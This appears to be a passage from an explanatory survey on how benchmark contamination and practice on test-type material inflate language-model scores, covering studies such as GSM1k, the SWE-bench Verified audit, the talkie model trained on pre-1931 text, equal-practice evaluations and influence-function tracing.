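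Each model then took both tests with the same prompt format, which included five solved examples from GSM8K's training set. The largest drops from GSM8K to GSM1k were about 8 percentage points. Nearly all sizes and versions of Microsoft's Phi models and Mistral's models did worse on the new questions, as did the Yi, Gemma and CodeLlama families to a lesser degree. With 1,205 questions, a score near 80% has a standard error of about 1.2 points, so a drop of 1 or 2 points could be chance, but a drop of 8 is very unlikely to be. If leakage alone had raised a model's score from 72% to 80%, the formula implies that 29% of GSM8K had leaked.

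Even the models with large drops solved many new problems. Phi-2 lost 6 points but still solved more than half of GSM1k, about as many as Llama 2 70B, which is more than 25 times its size. The models could not have memorised these answers, because nobody had published the new questions.

The leading models of 2024, including the GPT, Claude and Gemini families, showed little or no drop, and some Claude models did slightly better on GSM1k. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the developers may have kept GSM8K out of the training data more carefully, or that the models may have become good enough to solve new problems whether or not they had seen the old ones. They lean towards the second explanation because Mistral Large was the only Mistral model without a drop, and the company seems unlikely to have cleaned the data for that model alone. The leakage formula also supports this explanation.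 A model that can solve 95% of new problems gains only one point if a fifth of the old test leaks. The lack of a drop therefore shows that these models didn't need to have seen GSM8K to score well on it, though they may have seen it.

To see whether leaks caused the drops in the other models, Zhang and colleagues compared each model's drop with the probability it gave to the GSM8K test questions. Models that gave the questions higher probability tended to have larger drops, with a rank correlation of 0.36 (p = 0.03; the abstract gives this figure as r²). Memorisation therefore probably explains part of the drops, but several models did not fit the pattern. Of all the models, Mixtral-8x22b gave the questions the lowest probability and its instruction-trained version gave them the highest, yet their drops were similar. The Llemma models gave the questions high probability and showed almost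 no drop. Their developers had found a few GSM8K questions in the training data, so a small leak need not inflate a score. Math-Shepherd-Mistral-7B-RL had one of the largest drops but gave the questions fairly low probability.

Zhang and colleagues suggest that developers may have collected training data similar to GSM8K, or chosen which version of a model to release by its score on the benchmark. Either practice could raise the score even if the training data contained no test questions.

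GSM1k rules out stored answers, but its annotators copied the style and number of steps of GSM8K, so most of its questions are like the bus problem rather than the one about two bakers. Good results on GSM1k therefore show that models can handle new questions of a familiar type.

### Leaks in a coding benchmark

GSM1k's results date from April to July 2024. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) shows that leaks remained a problem for later models on harder tests. SWE-bench Verified contains 500 programming tasks taken from 12 public Python projects. Each task comes from a report of a bug or missing feature that the project's programmers have since resolved. The model gets the report and the code from before the fix and must change the code, which is then checked by hidden tests. Because the projects are public, the original fixes are on the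 web, along with discussions and release notes.

OpenAI wanted to know why the best score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, so it examined 138 tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each task, and they found serious faults in 59.4% of them. In 35.5% of the tasks, the tests required details that the task didn't mention, such as a function called `get_annotation`, and so rejected correct solutions. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for features that weren't part of the task. A further 5.1% had other faults.

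This means that about 82 of the 500 tasks were nearly impossible to pass honestly, so the highest possible honest score was about 84%. GPT-5.2 nevertheless solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had considered almost impossible. One of them required a new parameter named `edit_only`, which the task description did not specify. GPT-5.2 wrote in its chain of thought that Django had added such a parameter around version 4.1. It had apparently learned this from material about later Django releases, so its training data included part of the answer even if it did not include the task itself.

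OpenAI then had GPT-5 question GPT-5.2-Chat, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash Preview about every task. GPT-5 had the original fix and 15 turns to try different prompts, while another model checked that GPT-5 had not revealed too much. Each of the three models being questioned reproduced some original fixes or details of the task text. GPT-5.2 gave the exact code change for one task from a fragment of the description. Claude Opus 4.5 quoted a programmer's comment word for word. Gemini 3 Flash reproduced details of a task's description and fix when given only the task's identification number.

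These examples prove that some tasks leaked into the training of all three models. They don't show what share of the 500 tasks leaked or how often a model uses such memories when it works on a task normally, so the leakage formula can't give a corrected score. OpenAI did find evidence that models were more likely to solve tasks they had seen, and it stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores. It recommended SWE-bench Pro instead, where the same questioning found fewer and milder leaks and no model reproduced a complete fix. OpenAI later reported that the best score on the public part of SWE-bench Pro had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, and that it had since audited that set in a similar way.

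### Reworded copies in the training data

According to *Silicon Bureaucracy and AI Test-Oriented Education* (2026), removing exact copies does not end contamination, because paraphrases, pieces of solutions, forum discussions and synthetic data can still lead a model to the right answer. To measure how common such material is, Spiesberger and colleagues studied Olmo 3, because its developers had published its training data. They searched all of the data from the later training stages and the 1% sample of pretraining data.

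They looked for semantic duplicates, which they define as training texts that differ in wording from a test question but teach enough to solve it. Such a text may pose the same task, pose a broader one that includes it, or supply the key idea. For each test question, they retrieved the most similar training texts and had Google's Gemini 3 Flash judge up to 100 from each training dataset. They then compared its judgements with their own on 190 pairs. Gemini seldom counted an unrelated pair as a duplicate, but it missed 30% of the Codeforces pairs in which the training text only partly matched the test question, so the true number of duplicates is probably higher than they report.

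Every question in MBPP, a set of short Python tasks, had at least one semantic duplicate, as did 76% of Codeforces questions. None were found for MuSR, a set of reasoning problems in story form. Olmo 3's reinforcement learning data also contained exact copies of at least 49.5% of the test questions from ZebraLogic, a set of logic puzzles. The Olmo team has since corrected this.

The figure for MBPP is less serious than it sounds. One MBPP task is to write a function that flattens a nested list, turning a list of lists into a single plain list. The duplicate in the training data is a different program that does the same job. Any large collection of Python code probably contains dozens of versions of this routine exercise. A human programmer who has flattened lists before has not cheated on the test, but an examiner would learn little from this task about how the programmer handles new problems.

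Spiesberger and colleagues then checked how many of the duplicate pairs the usual filters would have removed.

| Filter | Codeforces pairs removed | MBPP pairs removed |
|---|---|---|
| 13-gram overlap, as for GPT-3 | 6.09% | 0.10% |
| 50-character match, as for GPT-4 | 6.52% | 0.27% |
| Olmo 3's full procedure | 5.83% | 0.10% |
| Claude Opus 4.5's full procedure | 0.78% | 0.04% |
| All the tested filters together | 10.87% | 0.57% |

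The filters may do better on raw data, because Olmo 3's developers had already filtered much of this text and presumably removed many of the easy matches. Even so, the results show that a developer who follows standard practice can leave plenty of reworded test material in the data.

To test whether this matters, the researchers trained Olmo 3 further on duplicates of half the questions in a test and then gave it both halves. The training examples included chains of thought written by Claude Opus 4.5. On MuSR, accuracy started at 66.0%, and training on one kind of reworded duplicate brought it to 87.5% on the half with duplicates and 87.9% on the other. Exact copies had almost the same effect. On MBPP, exact copies raised accuracy by 16.6 points on the half with duplicates but only 2.4 on the other, while reworded versions raised it by 8.7 points on the half with duplicates and 7.2 on the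 other. On ZebraLogic, reworded puzzles hardly helped, and one set of heavily altered puzzles lowered accuracy on both halves by more than 8 points.

Spiesberger and colleagues also tested a number of duplicates closer to what they had found in real training data. They mixed 500 MuSR duplicates into 10,000 training examples, four for each question in one half of the test, and compared this with training on 10,000 clean examples. After ten passes through the data, accuracy on the other half was about 10 to 11 points higher than with clean data in all three models, Olmo 3, Qwen3 and Qwen3.5. Part of the difference for Olmo 3 arose because the version trained on clean data got worse during training. Four duplicates per question is realistic, but one training example in twenty was a MuSR problem, which is a lot of practice on a single test.

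These gains undermine the leakage formula, which assumes that leaking a question raises a model's score on that question alone. On MuSR, the questions without duplicates improved as much as the others. A developer who found the leaked questions and left them out of the score would still report an inflated figure.

The gains may not be as narrow as the researchers believe. They call the gains "shallow generalization" because MuSR training didn't improve results on TrueDetective, a test with similar problems. But Olmo 3 scored 28% on TrueDetective, where guessing would give about 24%, so the test may have been too hard to show any improvement. Training on reworded duplicates of MBPP problems raised the score on HumanEval, a separate programming test, from 55.3% to 67.0%, a larger gain than on MBPP itself. Training on the most similar texts that were not duplicates didn't help with MuSR, but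 the training data contained nothing much like a MuSR problem, so that comparison can't separate the effect of duplicates from the effect of practice on the same type of problem.

### Tests that are newer than the training data

A model cannot have trained on a question written after its training cutoff, the date when the collection of training text ends. Many researchers therefore test models on material from after that date. The Pharo study, for example, used a cutoff date to choose its test code, to reduce the chance that the models had trained on it.

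This works only if the cutoff is right for every stage of training, since developers often add newer data in later stages. The question must also be new in substance. A contest problem from last week may be an old problem with different names, and a recent bug fix may repeat one that another project made years ago. Such tests also become outdated quickly, because the next generation of models may train on the questions once they are public. Zhang and colleagues kept GSM1k private for this reason, although they had to send the questions to the companies whose models they tested. Spiesberger and colleagues recommend benchmarks that keep adding new questions.

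Researchers can also train a model on text that predates whole subjects, instead of writing new questions for current models.

### A model trained on text from before 1931

In *Introducing talkie*, Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026) describe talkie, a 13-billion-parameter model trained on 260 billion tokens of English text published before 1931. The text comes from books, newspapers, periodicals, scientific journals, patents and court decisions. They chose this cutoff because earlier works are out of copyright in the United States. Programmable digital computers did not yet exist, and Python appeared only in 1991, so a Python problem is about as unlike talkie's training text as a test question can be.

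For comparison, the researchers trained a twin of Talkie on modern text, using the same architecture and amount of computation. The twin's training data was 260 billion tokens of FineWeb, a collection of web pages, according to its model page, talkie-lm's *talkie-web-13b-base*. Talkie scored lower than the twin on standard tests, but about half of the difference disappeared when the researchers removed questions that nobody could have answered in 1930. The two did about equally well on basic language understanding and work with numbers.

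Some of the remaining difference may come from transcription errors. Every page was scanned and converted by character-recognition software, which garbled many words. In controlled experiments, models trained on old text converted by ordinary recognition software learned only 30% as efficiently as models trained on human transcriptions. Simple automatic corrections raised this to 70%. The comparison with the twin therefore doesn't isolate the effect of what people wrote about before 1931.

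Levine and colleagues tested whether models trained on old text could learn to program from examples. They put a few randomly chosen Python functions in the prompt and measured pass@100 on HumanEval, a set of 164 Python problems. They compared pairs of old-text and web-trained models of several sizes, covering roughly a thousandfold range of training computation. The old-text models improved slowly and steadily with scale but did far worse than the web-trained models, whose training data included code. The axis of the published chart ends at 25%, so even the web-trained models probably solved no more than about a quarter of the problems.

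All the correct programs from the old-text models were very simple. Some were a single line, such as one that adds two inputs. Others slightly changed an example in the prompt. In the most striking case, the prompt contained a function that encodes a message by moving each letter five places along the alphabet, and Talkie had to write the function that decodes it. It copied the encoding function and changed a plus sign to a minus sign.

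Levine and colleagues think that this suggests an understanding of inverse functions. That may be right, since books from before 1931 explain ciphers and algebra, and a model could have learned from them that subtraction undoes addition. But the solution differs by only one character from text already in the prompt, and the model had 100 attempts, so it could have found the solution by luck if it made small random changes to the code each time. The share of single attempts that succeeded would help to distinguish these explanations. The result does show that next-word training on text without computer code can produce a model that continues Python well enough to solve a few very easy problems, but it is much weaker evidence that the model can work out a program for itself.

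Levine and colleagues call such models "contamination-free by construction", but they also report leaks, because some documents carry the wrong date and some old books come with modern introductions or footnotes. They trained a classifier to find documents with anachronistic phrases, but it missed some. An earlier 7-billion-parameter version of talkie could identify Franklin Roosevelt as president in 1936 and name several of his laws. The 13-billion-parameter version can give some details about the Second World War, the United Nations and the division of Germany.

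These leaks matter a great deal for experiments on whether talkie can predict history, but less for experiments on Python, because a few modern prefaces to old books are unlikely to teach a model to program. There is also evidence that most later text stayed out of the training data. Levine and colleagues measured how well talkie predicted nearly 5,000 short descriptions of historical events from the *New York Times*. Its predictions became worse for events after 1930, especially those of the 1950s and 1960s, before levelling off.

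*A Language Model from 1913* (2026) makes a similar comparison for several models trained on old text, measuring loss in bits per byte (lower is better). Talkie's base model scores 1.138 on text from before its cutoff and 1.605 on later text, an increase of 41%. TypewriterLM, the paper's own 7-billion-parameter model with a cutoff of 1913, goes from 1.235 to 1.604, an increase of 30%. A model trained on a lot of later text should show a smaller increase. But the figures cannot measure leakage exactly, because older and newer texts also differ in style and subject.

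A follow-up experiment trained talkie on far more programming examples than a prompt can hold. In *talkie-1930-coder*, the developer ricdomolm describes fine-tuning the base model on 100,000 recordings of programming agents working on software tasks. The resulting model attempted 446 tasks from SWE-bench Verified once in each of five runs. It solved 16 to 23 tasks per run, an average of 4.48%. The web-trained twin, after the same fine-tuning, averaged 5.75% over three runs.

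The two models differ by about six tasks out of 446, which is hard to distinguish from chance with so few runs. So a model pretrained on text that didn't discuss computers came close to one pretrained on the modern web, although both scores are so low that the test may not separate the models well. Talkie also had programming experience by then, because the 100,000 recordings used to fine-tune it contained plenty of code and showed how to approach this kind of task. Giving the same fine-tuning to a model with no pretraining would show how much of either score came from pretraining, on old books or web pages, and how much came from fine-tuning.

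## Practice on the type of test without its questions

A student can legitimately prepare for an exam by working through ten years of past papers. She hasn't seen this year's questions, but she learns how examiners word questions and which methods tend to come up. She will probably score higher than an equally able classmate who hasn't practiced on past papers. A language model can get similar preparation from its training data. In *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025) distinguish this training on the test task from contamination, which is more like seeing this year's paper in advance.

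Searches for leaked questions don't detect test-task training, because the practice material contains none of the test's questions, and writing a new test of the same type doesn't prevent it. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues don't consider such training malpractice, since developers have good reasons to want models that can answer questions. But the argument from exam scores assumes that nobody trained the model for the test, which can be false even if every question is new.

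### How practice gets into next-word training

Developers choose the text that a base model learns to predict. Some add instruction data, or requests followed by good answers. According to Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues, the developers of Qwen, Olmo 1.7 and MAP-Neo included such data in pretraining.

Developers can also rewrite ordinary text as questions and answers, as Stability AI did with part of the data for StableLM 2. A sentence such as "The Rhine rises in the Swiss Alps" might become "Where does the Rhine rise? In the Swiss Alps." The fact is the same, but the model also gets practice recalling it when asked.

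Practice can enter less visibly when developers choose training data by benchmark results. Google and Meta chose the data mixtures for Gemma and Llama 3 partly by training models on different mixtures and comparing their scores. A mixture with more exam-like pages may well score higher, even if nobody meant to add exam practice. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) describes a method that deliberately selects data to suit benchmarks. It scores every document in a large web collection by how much it should help with the training examples that come with benchmarks, and can keep only the highest-scoring documents.

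### Older and newer models at equal compute

Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues wanted to know how much of the progress in base models came from such practice. They tested 56 base models with 70 million to 70 billion parameters on MMLU's multiple-choice questions and GSM8K's word problems. They split the models into those trained before and after November 2023 because developers' reports began to mention such practice around then.

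Newer models often train on more text, so a fair comparison has to account for computation. The researchers estimated training computation in FLOPs, or single arithmetic operations, as 6 × parameters × training tokens. Llama 2 70B trained on 2 trillion tokens, which gives 8.4 × 10²³ FLOPs. Llama 3 8B is much smaller but trained on 15 trillion tokens, which gives 7.2 × 10²³ FLOPs, so the two models used similar amounts of computation.

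They then fitted this equation to the scores:

A = α × max(0, log C − c) + θN + r

A is the model's accuracy, C is its pretraining compute and r is the accuracy of random guessing, which is 25% on MMLU. The constant c sets a compute threshold below which the first term is zero, so an older model can only guess. Above the threshold, accuracy rises in proportion to the logarithm of compute, at a rate set by α. N is 1 for newer models and 0 for older ones, so θ is the predicted advantage in accuracy of a newer model over an older one with the same compute.

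The estimate of θ was 7.3 percentage points on MMLU and 19.1 on GSM8K. If an older model scored 45% on MMLU, a newer one with the same compute would be expected to score about 52%.

### The same practice for every model

To see whether practice explained this advantage, Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues fine-tuned all 56 models on the same material, going through it three times with each model. For MMLU, they used about 100,000 questions from the training sets of other multiple-choice benchmarks, and for GSM8K, about 600,000 mathematics examples from two public collections.

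The newer models' advantage shrank to about half a point on both tests, too little to distinguish from chance. The older models gained much more from the practice, and some rose from the level of guessing to well above it. The newer models gained little, as one would expect if they had already had similar practice.

The researchers also recreated the newer models' advantage by fine-tuning a copy of each older model on the practice material. The copies outscored the originals by 8.6 points on MMLU and 22.3 on GSM8K, slightly larger leads than the newer models had. After both groups received further practice, the difference fell to 0.6 points.

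To check whether the fine-tuning settings happened to suit the older models, the researchers gave each newer model the best of five learning rates (how far the weights move at each step) on MMLU. The difference was still only half a point. A harder problem is that most developers keep their training data secret, so nobody can measure directly how much practice the newer models had. The estimates are also imprecise. In a further analysis of GSM8K, the advantage not explained by practice was estimated at zero with a standard error of 3.2 points, so the analysis could have missed a real improvement of several points.

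On some harder tests, newer models kept part of their lead after practice. Their lead fell only from 1.6 to 1.3 points on the most difficult problems in MATH, and from 3.6 to 2.4 on MMLU Pro, which has ten options per question. But most of the practice questions had four options, and when the researchers cut MMLU Pro to four options, practice reduced the lead from 4.9 points to a statistically insignificant 1.6. The practice may also have been a poor match for the MATH problems, which contain far more mathematical notation. The newer models may still have been better at hard mathematics.

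### The same questions in another format

Older and newer models also differed in how they handled lettered options. ARC Challenge, a set of school-level questions, and HellaSwag, a test of common sense, both have four options per question, and testers usually score each option separately. In this format, older and newer models with equal compute did about equally well. When Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues listed the options under letters, as MMLU does, the newer models led by 12.0 points on ARC and 11.4 on HellaSwag. Practice on multiple-choice questions from other benchmarks reduced these leads to 1.4 and 0.9 points.

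Leaked answers are an unlikely explanation because the questions were the same in both formats, and a model that had memorised the answers should have had an advantage in the usual format too. In the reverse experiment, the researchers scored each MMLU option separately, and the advantage of the newer models fell from 6.8 points to 0.8. For a given amount of compute, the newer models' advantage apparently came from being better at picking the right letter rather than from greater knowledge of the material MMLU tests. Small models are especially prone to choosing A whatever the question.

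### Abilities that seem to appear suddenly

Researchers call an ability emergent if small models show no sign of it and larger ones improve sharply beyond some scale. Such jumps are a concern because researchers could not predict them by testing small models. On MMLU and GSM8K, two standard examples, models score near chance up to a certain amount of compute and then improve quickly.

Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues measured how this threshold, c in their equation, changed as the older models got more practice on MMLU-style questions. They also fitted a straight line to accuracy against the logarithm of compute and recorded R², the share of the variation in scores that the line explains.

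| Practice examples | Threshold on MMLU (FLOPs) | R² of the straight line |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.3 × 10²² | 0.63 |
| 6,400 | 5.6 × 10²¹ | 0.80 |
| 16,000 | 1.1 × 10²¹ | 0.91 |
| 64,000 | 5.6 × 10²⁰ | 0.95 |

Without practice, a model had to be about the size of Pythia 6.9B to beat guessing. After 64,000 examples, one about the size of Pythia 410M could. The compute threshold on GSM8K also fell, from 2.2 × 10²² to 1.3 × 10²¹ FLOPs after 320,000 examples.

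Some researchers had attributed sudden jumps in performance to the scoring rule, since accuracy gives no credit to a model that gets closer to the right answer without choosing it. They suggested the Brier score, which measures how far the model's probabilities are from the correct answer. But the jump on MMLU remained with the Brier score. Scoring each option separately made it much smoother, which suggests that the lettered format had understated the smaller models' knowledge.

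A sudden rise in a test score is therefore weak evidence that the underlying ability appeared suddenly. Some abilities may still appear suddenly. Practice moved the thresholds but didn't remove them, and the experiments covered only multiple-choice questions and school mathematics. The results don't explain, for example, why chains of thought helped only the largest models in early experiments with that method.

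### Inflated scores or hidden ability

These results can be read as showing that newer models' scores are inflated. Before practice, Qwen 1.5 clearly beat Llama 2, and every Pythia model did no better than chance on MMLU and GSM8K. After equal practice, all three families followed nearly the same trend, so the earlier gap may not have meant that Qwen could reason and Pythia could not. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues also compared the best scores at each level of compute before and after November 2023, and found that equal practice cut the apparent progress to about a sixth.

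A more favourable reading is that practice revealed ability that next-word training had already built. The practice material for MMLU was only about 30 million tokens, compared with 300 billion in Pythia's pretraining. It also taught few of the facts that MMLU tests. Wang and Heckel (2026), in *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks*, point out that most of it tests reading comprehension. Scores after practice still depended heavily on pretraining. The fitted equation, in which compute is the main variable, explained 99% of the variation on MMLU and 96% on GSM8K.

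The close link with compute doesn't prove that models had the ability before practice, because pretraining might only have made them faster learners. On MMLU, the change of format helps to rule this out, since older models showed as much knowledge as newer ones when they didn't have to choose a letter, even without fine-tuning. GSM8K has no such check, and the practice for it used 200 million tokens of mathematics, which could have taught the models methods they lacked. The claim that models already had the ability is therefore well supported for knowledge questions but only plausible for multi-step arithmetic.

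A high score from a newer base model can show that the model solves new questions on a given type of test, but it doesn't show that next-word training produced that ability without practice on that type of test.

### Testing after equal practice

In *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026) extended the method to 61 models and 24 benchmarks. They fine-tuned each model on at most 50,000 examples from each benchmark's training set, producing 1,464 fine-tuned models, and then gave each one the test for its benchmark.

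Different benchmarks ranked the models more similarly after practice. The measure of agreement was Kendall's τ, which is the share of pairs of models that two benchmarks rank the same way minus the share they rank in opposite ways. The average τ rose from 0.52 without practice to 0.76 with it. If there are no ties, two benchmarks agreed on average on about 76% of pairs of models without practice and 88% with it. Agreement improved for 274 of the 276 pairs of benchmarks.

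The researchers also measured how well each model predicted text from 2025, which was newer than any of the models. Base models that predicted this text better before fine-tuning tended to score higher on the benchmarks after it, and the rankings agreed closely, with an average τ of 0.78. This supports the view that next-word training builds something useful for many tests, although faster learning could produce the same pattern. Most of the benchmarks were multiple-choice, and no model had more than 14 billion parameters.

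Equal practice requires suitable material, which many benchmarks lack. Wang and Heckel fine-tuned the same small mathematics model separately on 1,000 examples from each of four collections, and its score on 500 MATH problems varied by more than 16 points depending on the collection. They proposed a form of reinforcement learning that first trains the model on a single question with a known answer. The model then answers each test question 32 times, and the training program rewards the answers that agree with the majority, without using the answer key.

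They applied this to Qwen2.5-Math base models and to versions that other researchers had trained further for reasoning. In published scores, the further-trained versions of the 7-billion-parameter model averaged 27 points higher than the base model. After equal practice, that lead almost disappeared, though part of the original difference may reflect the different set-ups behind the published scores. DeepSeek-R1-Distill, which had learned from a stronger model's chains of thought, kept its advantage, so familiarity with the task doesn't explain every gain.

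Practising on the test questions themselves, without the answers, seems to give models little extra advantage on those questions. When the researchers had models practise on half of the MATH problems, the models scored about as well on the other half. A greater risk is that most of a model's responses can agree on a wrong answer. On a test of medical diagnosis, one model that skipped the practice question with a known answer ended up diagnosing appendicitis in 99.93% of its responses. It earned the reward because its answers agreed, but only 25% of them were right.

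### What mid-training contains

Developers' reports from 2025 and 2026 describe much more practice than these experiments used, most of it during mid-training. The table groups by type the sources that Ettinger and colleagues list for Olmo 3's final mid-training mix.

| Type of text | Share of 100 billion tokens | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Web pages and academic documents | 32.5% | Pages about science and technology |
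| Code | 20.0% | Python programs that a model had rewritten |
| Synthetic mathematics | 19.2% | New problems modelled on the MATH training set |
| Questions and answers | 13.9% | Multiple-choice questions made from Reddit discussions |
| Chains of thought | 8.3% | Worked reasoning by other models |
| Instructions with answers | 6.1% | Data first made for fine-tuning |

Ettinger and colleagues kept structured task data out of the first stage of pretraining, partly because it tends to have "an outsized impact on evaluation results" and would have made other sources hard to compare. To test a candidate source for mid-training, they usually trained a model on 5 billion tokens of it mixed with 5 billion tokens of web text and checked its benchmark scores. For one source, they had a model write 100 new problems for each of the 7,500 in the MATH training set. This source raised the MATH score by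 13.2 points and the GSM8K score by 13.9.

A mathematics collection from the earlier OLMo 2 raised GSM8K scores by 38.2 points. Its creators had used those scores to measure its success, and *OLMo-Detect* (2026) lists the GSM8K training problems among its contents. OpenAI had also included GSM8K training problems in GPT-4's pretraining data. In the Wikipedia-based part of the new mix, a model wrote reading questions under constraints based on the instructions given to people who write such tests. The gains were concentrated in three reading benchmarks, DROP, SQuAD and CoQA. GPT-2 had been tested on CoQA without such practice.

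Other developers made similar choices. The *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* (2026) describes about 60 billion tokens of mid-training, with 40% for logic and reasoning, 30% for coding and software agents, and 30% for general chat. Solar Open's developers had other models write several solutions to each difficult question, then trained Solar Open on those solutions by next-token prediction (*Solar Open Technical Report*, 2026). *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) compares four training mixtures for Steerling-8B and adopts the only one that improved every benchmark. *MidTool* (2026) adds records of models using software tools, which extends practice to tasks in which a model has to take actions.

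Olmo 3's mid-training includes more than 450 times as many tokens of questions and answers as the practice set for MMLU, and nearly 100 times as much synthetic mathematics as the practice set for GSM8K. The argument that a little practice reveals existing ability is therefore harder to apply to recent base models, which have had enough practice to learn a good deal from it. Olmo 3 before mid-training would be a better test of what ordinary text can teach. Benchmarks had some influence even on that version, because Ettinger and colleagues chose the proportions of its pretraining data by training many small models and predicting which mixture would do best on a set of test tasks.

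## Recall, general procedure and surface pattern

Practice on a type of question raises a model's score, but the score doesn't show whether the model memorised solutions, learned the methods or picked up tricks for spotting the answer. To find out, researchers change the questions, trace the model's answers back to training documents or directly read some of the steps inside the model.

### Three routes to the right answer

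A model recalls an answer if it has stored a near copy of the question and repeats the answer that came with it. It may instead apply a general procedure learned from many texts, or follow a surface cue in the question's wording.

The baker fills 4 trays with 12 rolls each and sells 30, which leaves 18. A model may have stored this problem with its answer. It may work out how many rolls the baker made and subtract those he sold. Or it may have learned to multiply the first two numbers and subtract the third when a question contains three numbers and ends in "How many are left?" All three methods give 18, but they give different answers once the question changes.

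| Question | Recall | Surface cue | General procedure |
|---|---|---|---|
| A baker fills 4 trays with 12 rolls each and sells 30. How many are left? | 18 | 18 | 18 |
| A baker fills 7 trays with 15 rolls each and sells 48. How many are left? | 18 | 57 | 57 |
| A baker sells 48 rolls from 7 full trays of 15. How many are left? | 18 | 321 | 57 |
| A baker fills 7 trays with 15 rolls each. He sold 48 yesterday and none today. How many of today's rolls are left? | 18 | 57 | 105 |

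A model that has learned the right procedure can still make mistakes, as people do, and it makes more of them with larger numbers. A small drop in accuracy when a question's numbers are changed is therefore as consistent with a general procedure as with partial recall, unless the new arithmetic is no harder than the old.

Procedures can also be more or less general. Suppose the numbers in the second question are in base 9, where the digits stop at 8 and "10" means nine. The right answer is then 60. A model that has learned to multiply and subtract only in base 10 would answer 57, even though its procedure works for every such question in that base.

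### Tracing answers to training documents

Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024), in *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, looked for the documents behind a model's answers. Retraining the model without a document would show how much that document mattered, but nobody can afford to do this for millions of documents. An influence function estimates the effect without retraining:

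influence of document x = −∇f(θ)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(x, θ)

Here θ is the model's weights, L(x, θ) is the loss on the document, and f is the log-probability of the answer. −H⁻¹∇L estimates how the weights would change if the document counted for more in training. H, the Hessian, describes how sharply the loss on all the training data rises as the weights change, so it limits changes that would worsen the model's other predictions. ∇f measures how a small change in each weight affects the log-probability of the answer.

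Suppose a model has only two weights, and training on a document would change the first by 0.2 and the second by −0.1. If the answer's log-probability rises by 3 per unit of the first weight and by 1 per unit of the second, the document's influence is 3 × 0.2 − 1 × 0.1 = 0.5. The document therefore makes the answer e^0.5 ≈ 1.65 times as probable.

Ruis and colleagues applied this method to two of Cohere's Command R models, with 7 billion and 35 billion parameters. Each model answered 40 factual questions, such as which mountain is the tallest, and 40 questions that required a short calculation. Both models calculated the slope of the line between two points. The smaller one also did two-step arithmetic, such as (7 − 4) × 7, and the larger one solved linear equations. The researchers chose kinds of calculation that the models got right at least 80% of the time. They estimated the influence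 of 5 million pretraining documents (about 2.5 billion tokens) on every answer.

Ruis and colleagues searched the 500 most influential documents for each question. They found the answer to 55% of the smaller model's factual questions and 30% of the larger model's, which were more obscure. For the calculations, they found the answer only twice with the smaller model and never with the larger one, though they found steps of the calculation elsewhere in the sample for 13 of the 20 arithmetic questions.

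The documents that most influenced answers to calculation questions tended to show how to do the calculation. Documents that give the method for finding a slope, as a formula or as code, were among the 100 most influential for 16 of the 20 slope questions with the smaller model and for all 20 with the larger one. A document that influenced the answer to one slope question also tended to influence the answers to others, although their numbers differed. For factual questions, a document's influence on one answer usually didn't predict its influence on another. The researchers also tested questions that looked like the calculations but required no reasoning, and mostly found no correlation in influence between them, so similar wording is unlikely to explain the correlation between slope questions.

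These results are good evidence against recall for simple calculations, but the method has limits. The 5 million documents are only a sample of the pretraining data, and a few rare documents outside the sample may have mattered more than any in it. Ruis and colleagues think this unlikely because the influential documents in the sample were clearly relevant. The estimate also uses only some of the model's weights, and it measures the probability of an answer, not whether the answer is right. In a separate check, the researchers removed influential documents from fine-tuning data and retrained the smaller model. Its accuracy fell more than when they removed the same number at random.

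The models that wrote the answers had also been fine-tuned on instructions, and the study ignored the fine-tuning data. It calculated the documents' influence using the base versions, so the results concern what pretraining contributed, but they don't show how a base model would have answered.

The study is weaker evidence against the models relying on surface cues. A page of slope problems could teach a model the formula, or just a habit of subtracting numbers in a fixed order, which works as long as the question lists the points in the usual way. Influence also rarely carried over from one kind of calculation to another, so what the models learned seems to have been specific to each kind.

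### Familiar tasks under unfamiliar rules

A sufficiently general procedure should still work when one rule of a task changes. In *Reasoning or Reciting?*, Wu, Qiu and colleagues (2023) tested models on 11 tasks, each in its usual form and in a counterfactual form that changed an assumption. The models added two-digit numbers in base 10 and in bases 8, 9, 11 and 16. In base 9, for example, 27 + 62 is 100. The models also predicted the output of programs in an invented version of Python that numbers list items from 1 instead of 0, and judged whether chess openings were legal after the knights and bishops had swapped places.

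A model might fail the changed task only because it overlooked the new rule. The researchers therefore added an easier question that depended on the same rule. For base 9, where 10 comes right after 8, they asked which whole number follows a given one.

GPT-4, GPT-3.5, Claude and PaLM-2 all did substantially worse under the changed rules. In arithmetic, some scores fell from nearly perfect to nearly zero. GPT-4 usually passed the easier check, so it could apparently interpret the rule but not apply it reliably. Most scores were still above chance, which suggests that the models could carry over part of what they had learned.

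The models also did better with more common rules. All of them scored higher in bases 8 and 16, which programmers use, than in bases 9 and 11, although 9 and 11 are closer to 10. Adding up to 16 solved examples to the prompt narrowed the gap between GPT-4's performance in base 10 and its performance in bases 9, 11 and 16, but much of the gap remained.

Models may do worse on the changed tasks simply because those tasks are harder. Base 11 has an extra digit to keep track of, and people would also be slower and less accurate in it. Wu and colleagues accept that they could not make every pair equally difficult, but they expect people would manage the changed task given enough time. They also found that models that did better on the usual version generally did better on the changed one, and concluded that reasoning and reciting can occur together. All four models date from 2023 and none was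 a base model, so the scores don't measure today's products or the effect of next-word training alone.

### Common and rare answers

Next-word training rewards a model for giving high probability to common text. McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023), in *Embers of Autoregression*, predicted that this would affect models even on tasks with exactly one right answer. (Autoregression is another name for predicting each token from those before it.)

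One of their tests used shift ciphers, in which every letter moves a fixed number of places along the alphabet. The decoding procedure is the same for every message, but GPT-4 decoded 51% of messages correctly when the answer was a likely sentence and only 13% when it was an unlikely sequence of words. When asked to reverse the order of a list of words, it scored 97% if the result was a likely sentence and 53% if it was not.

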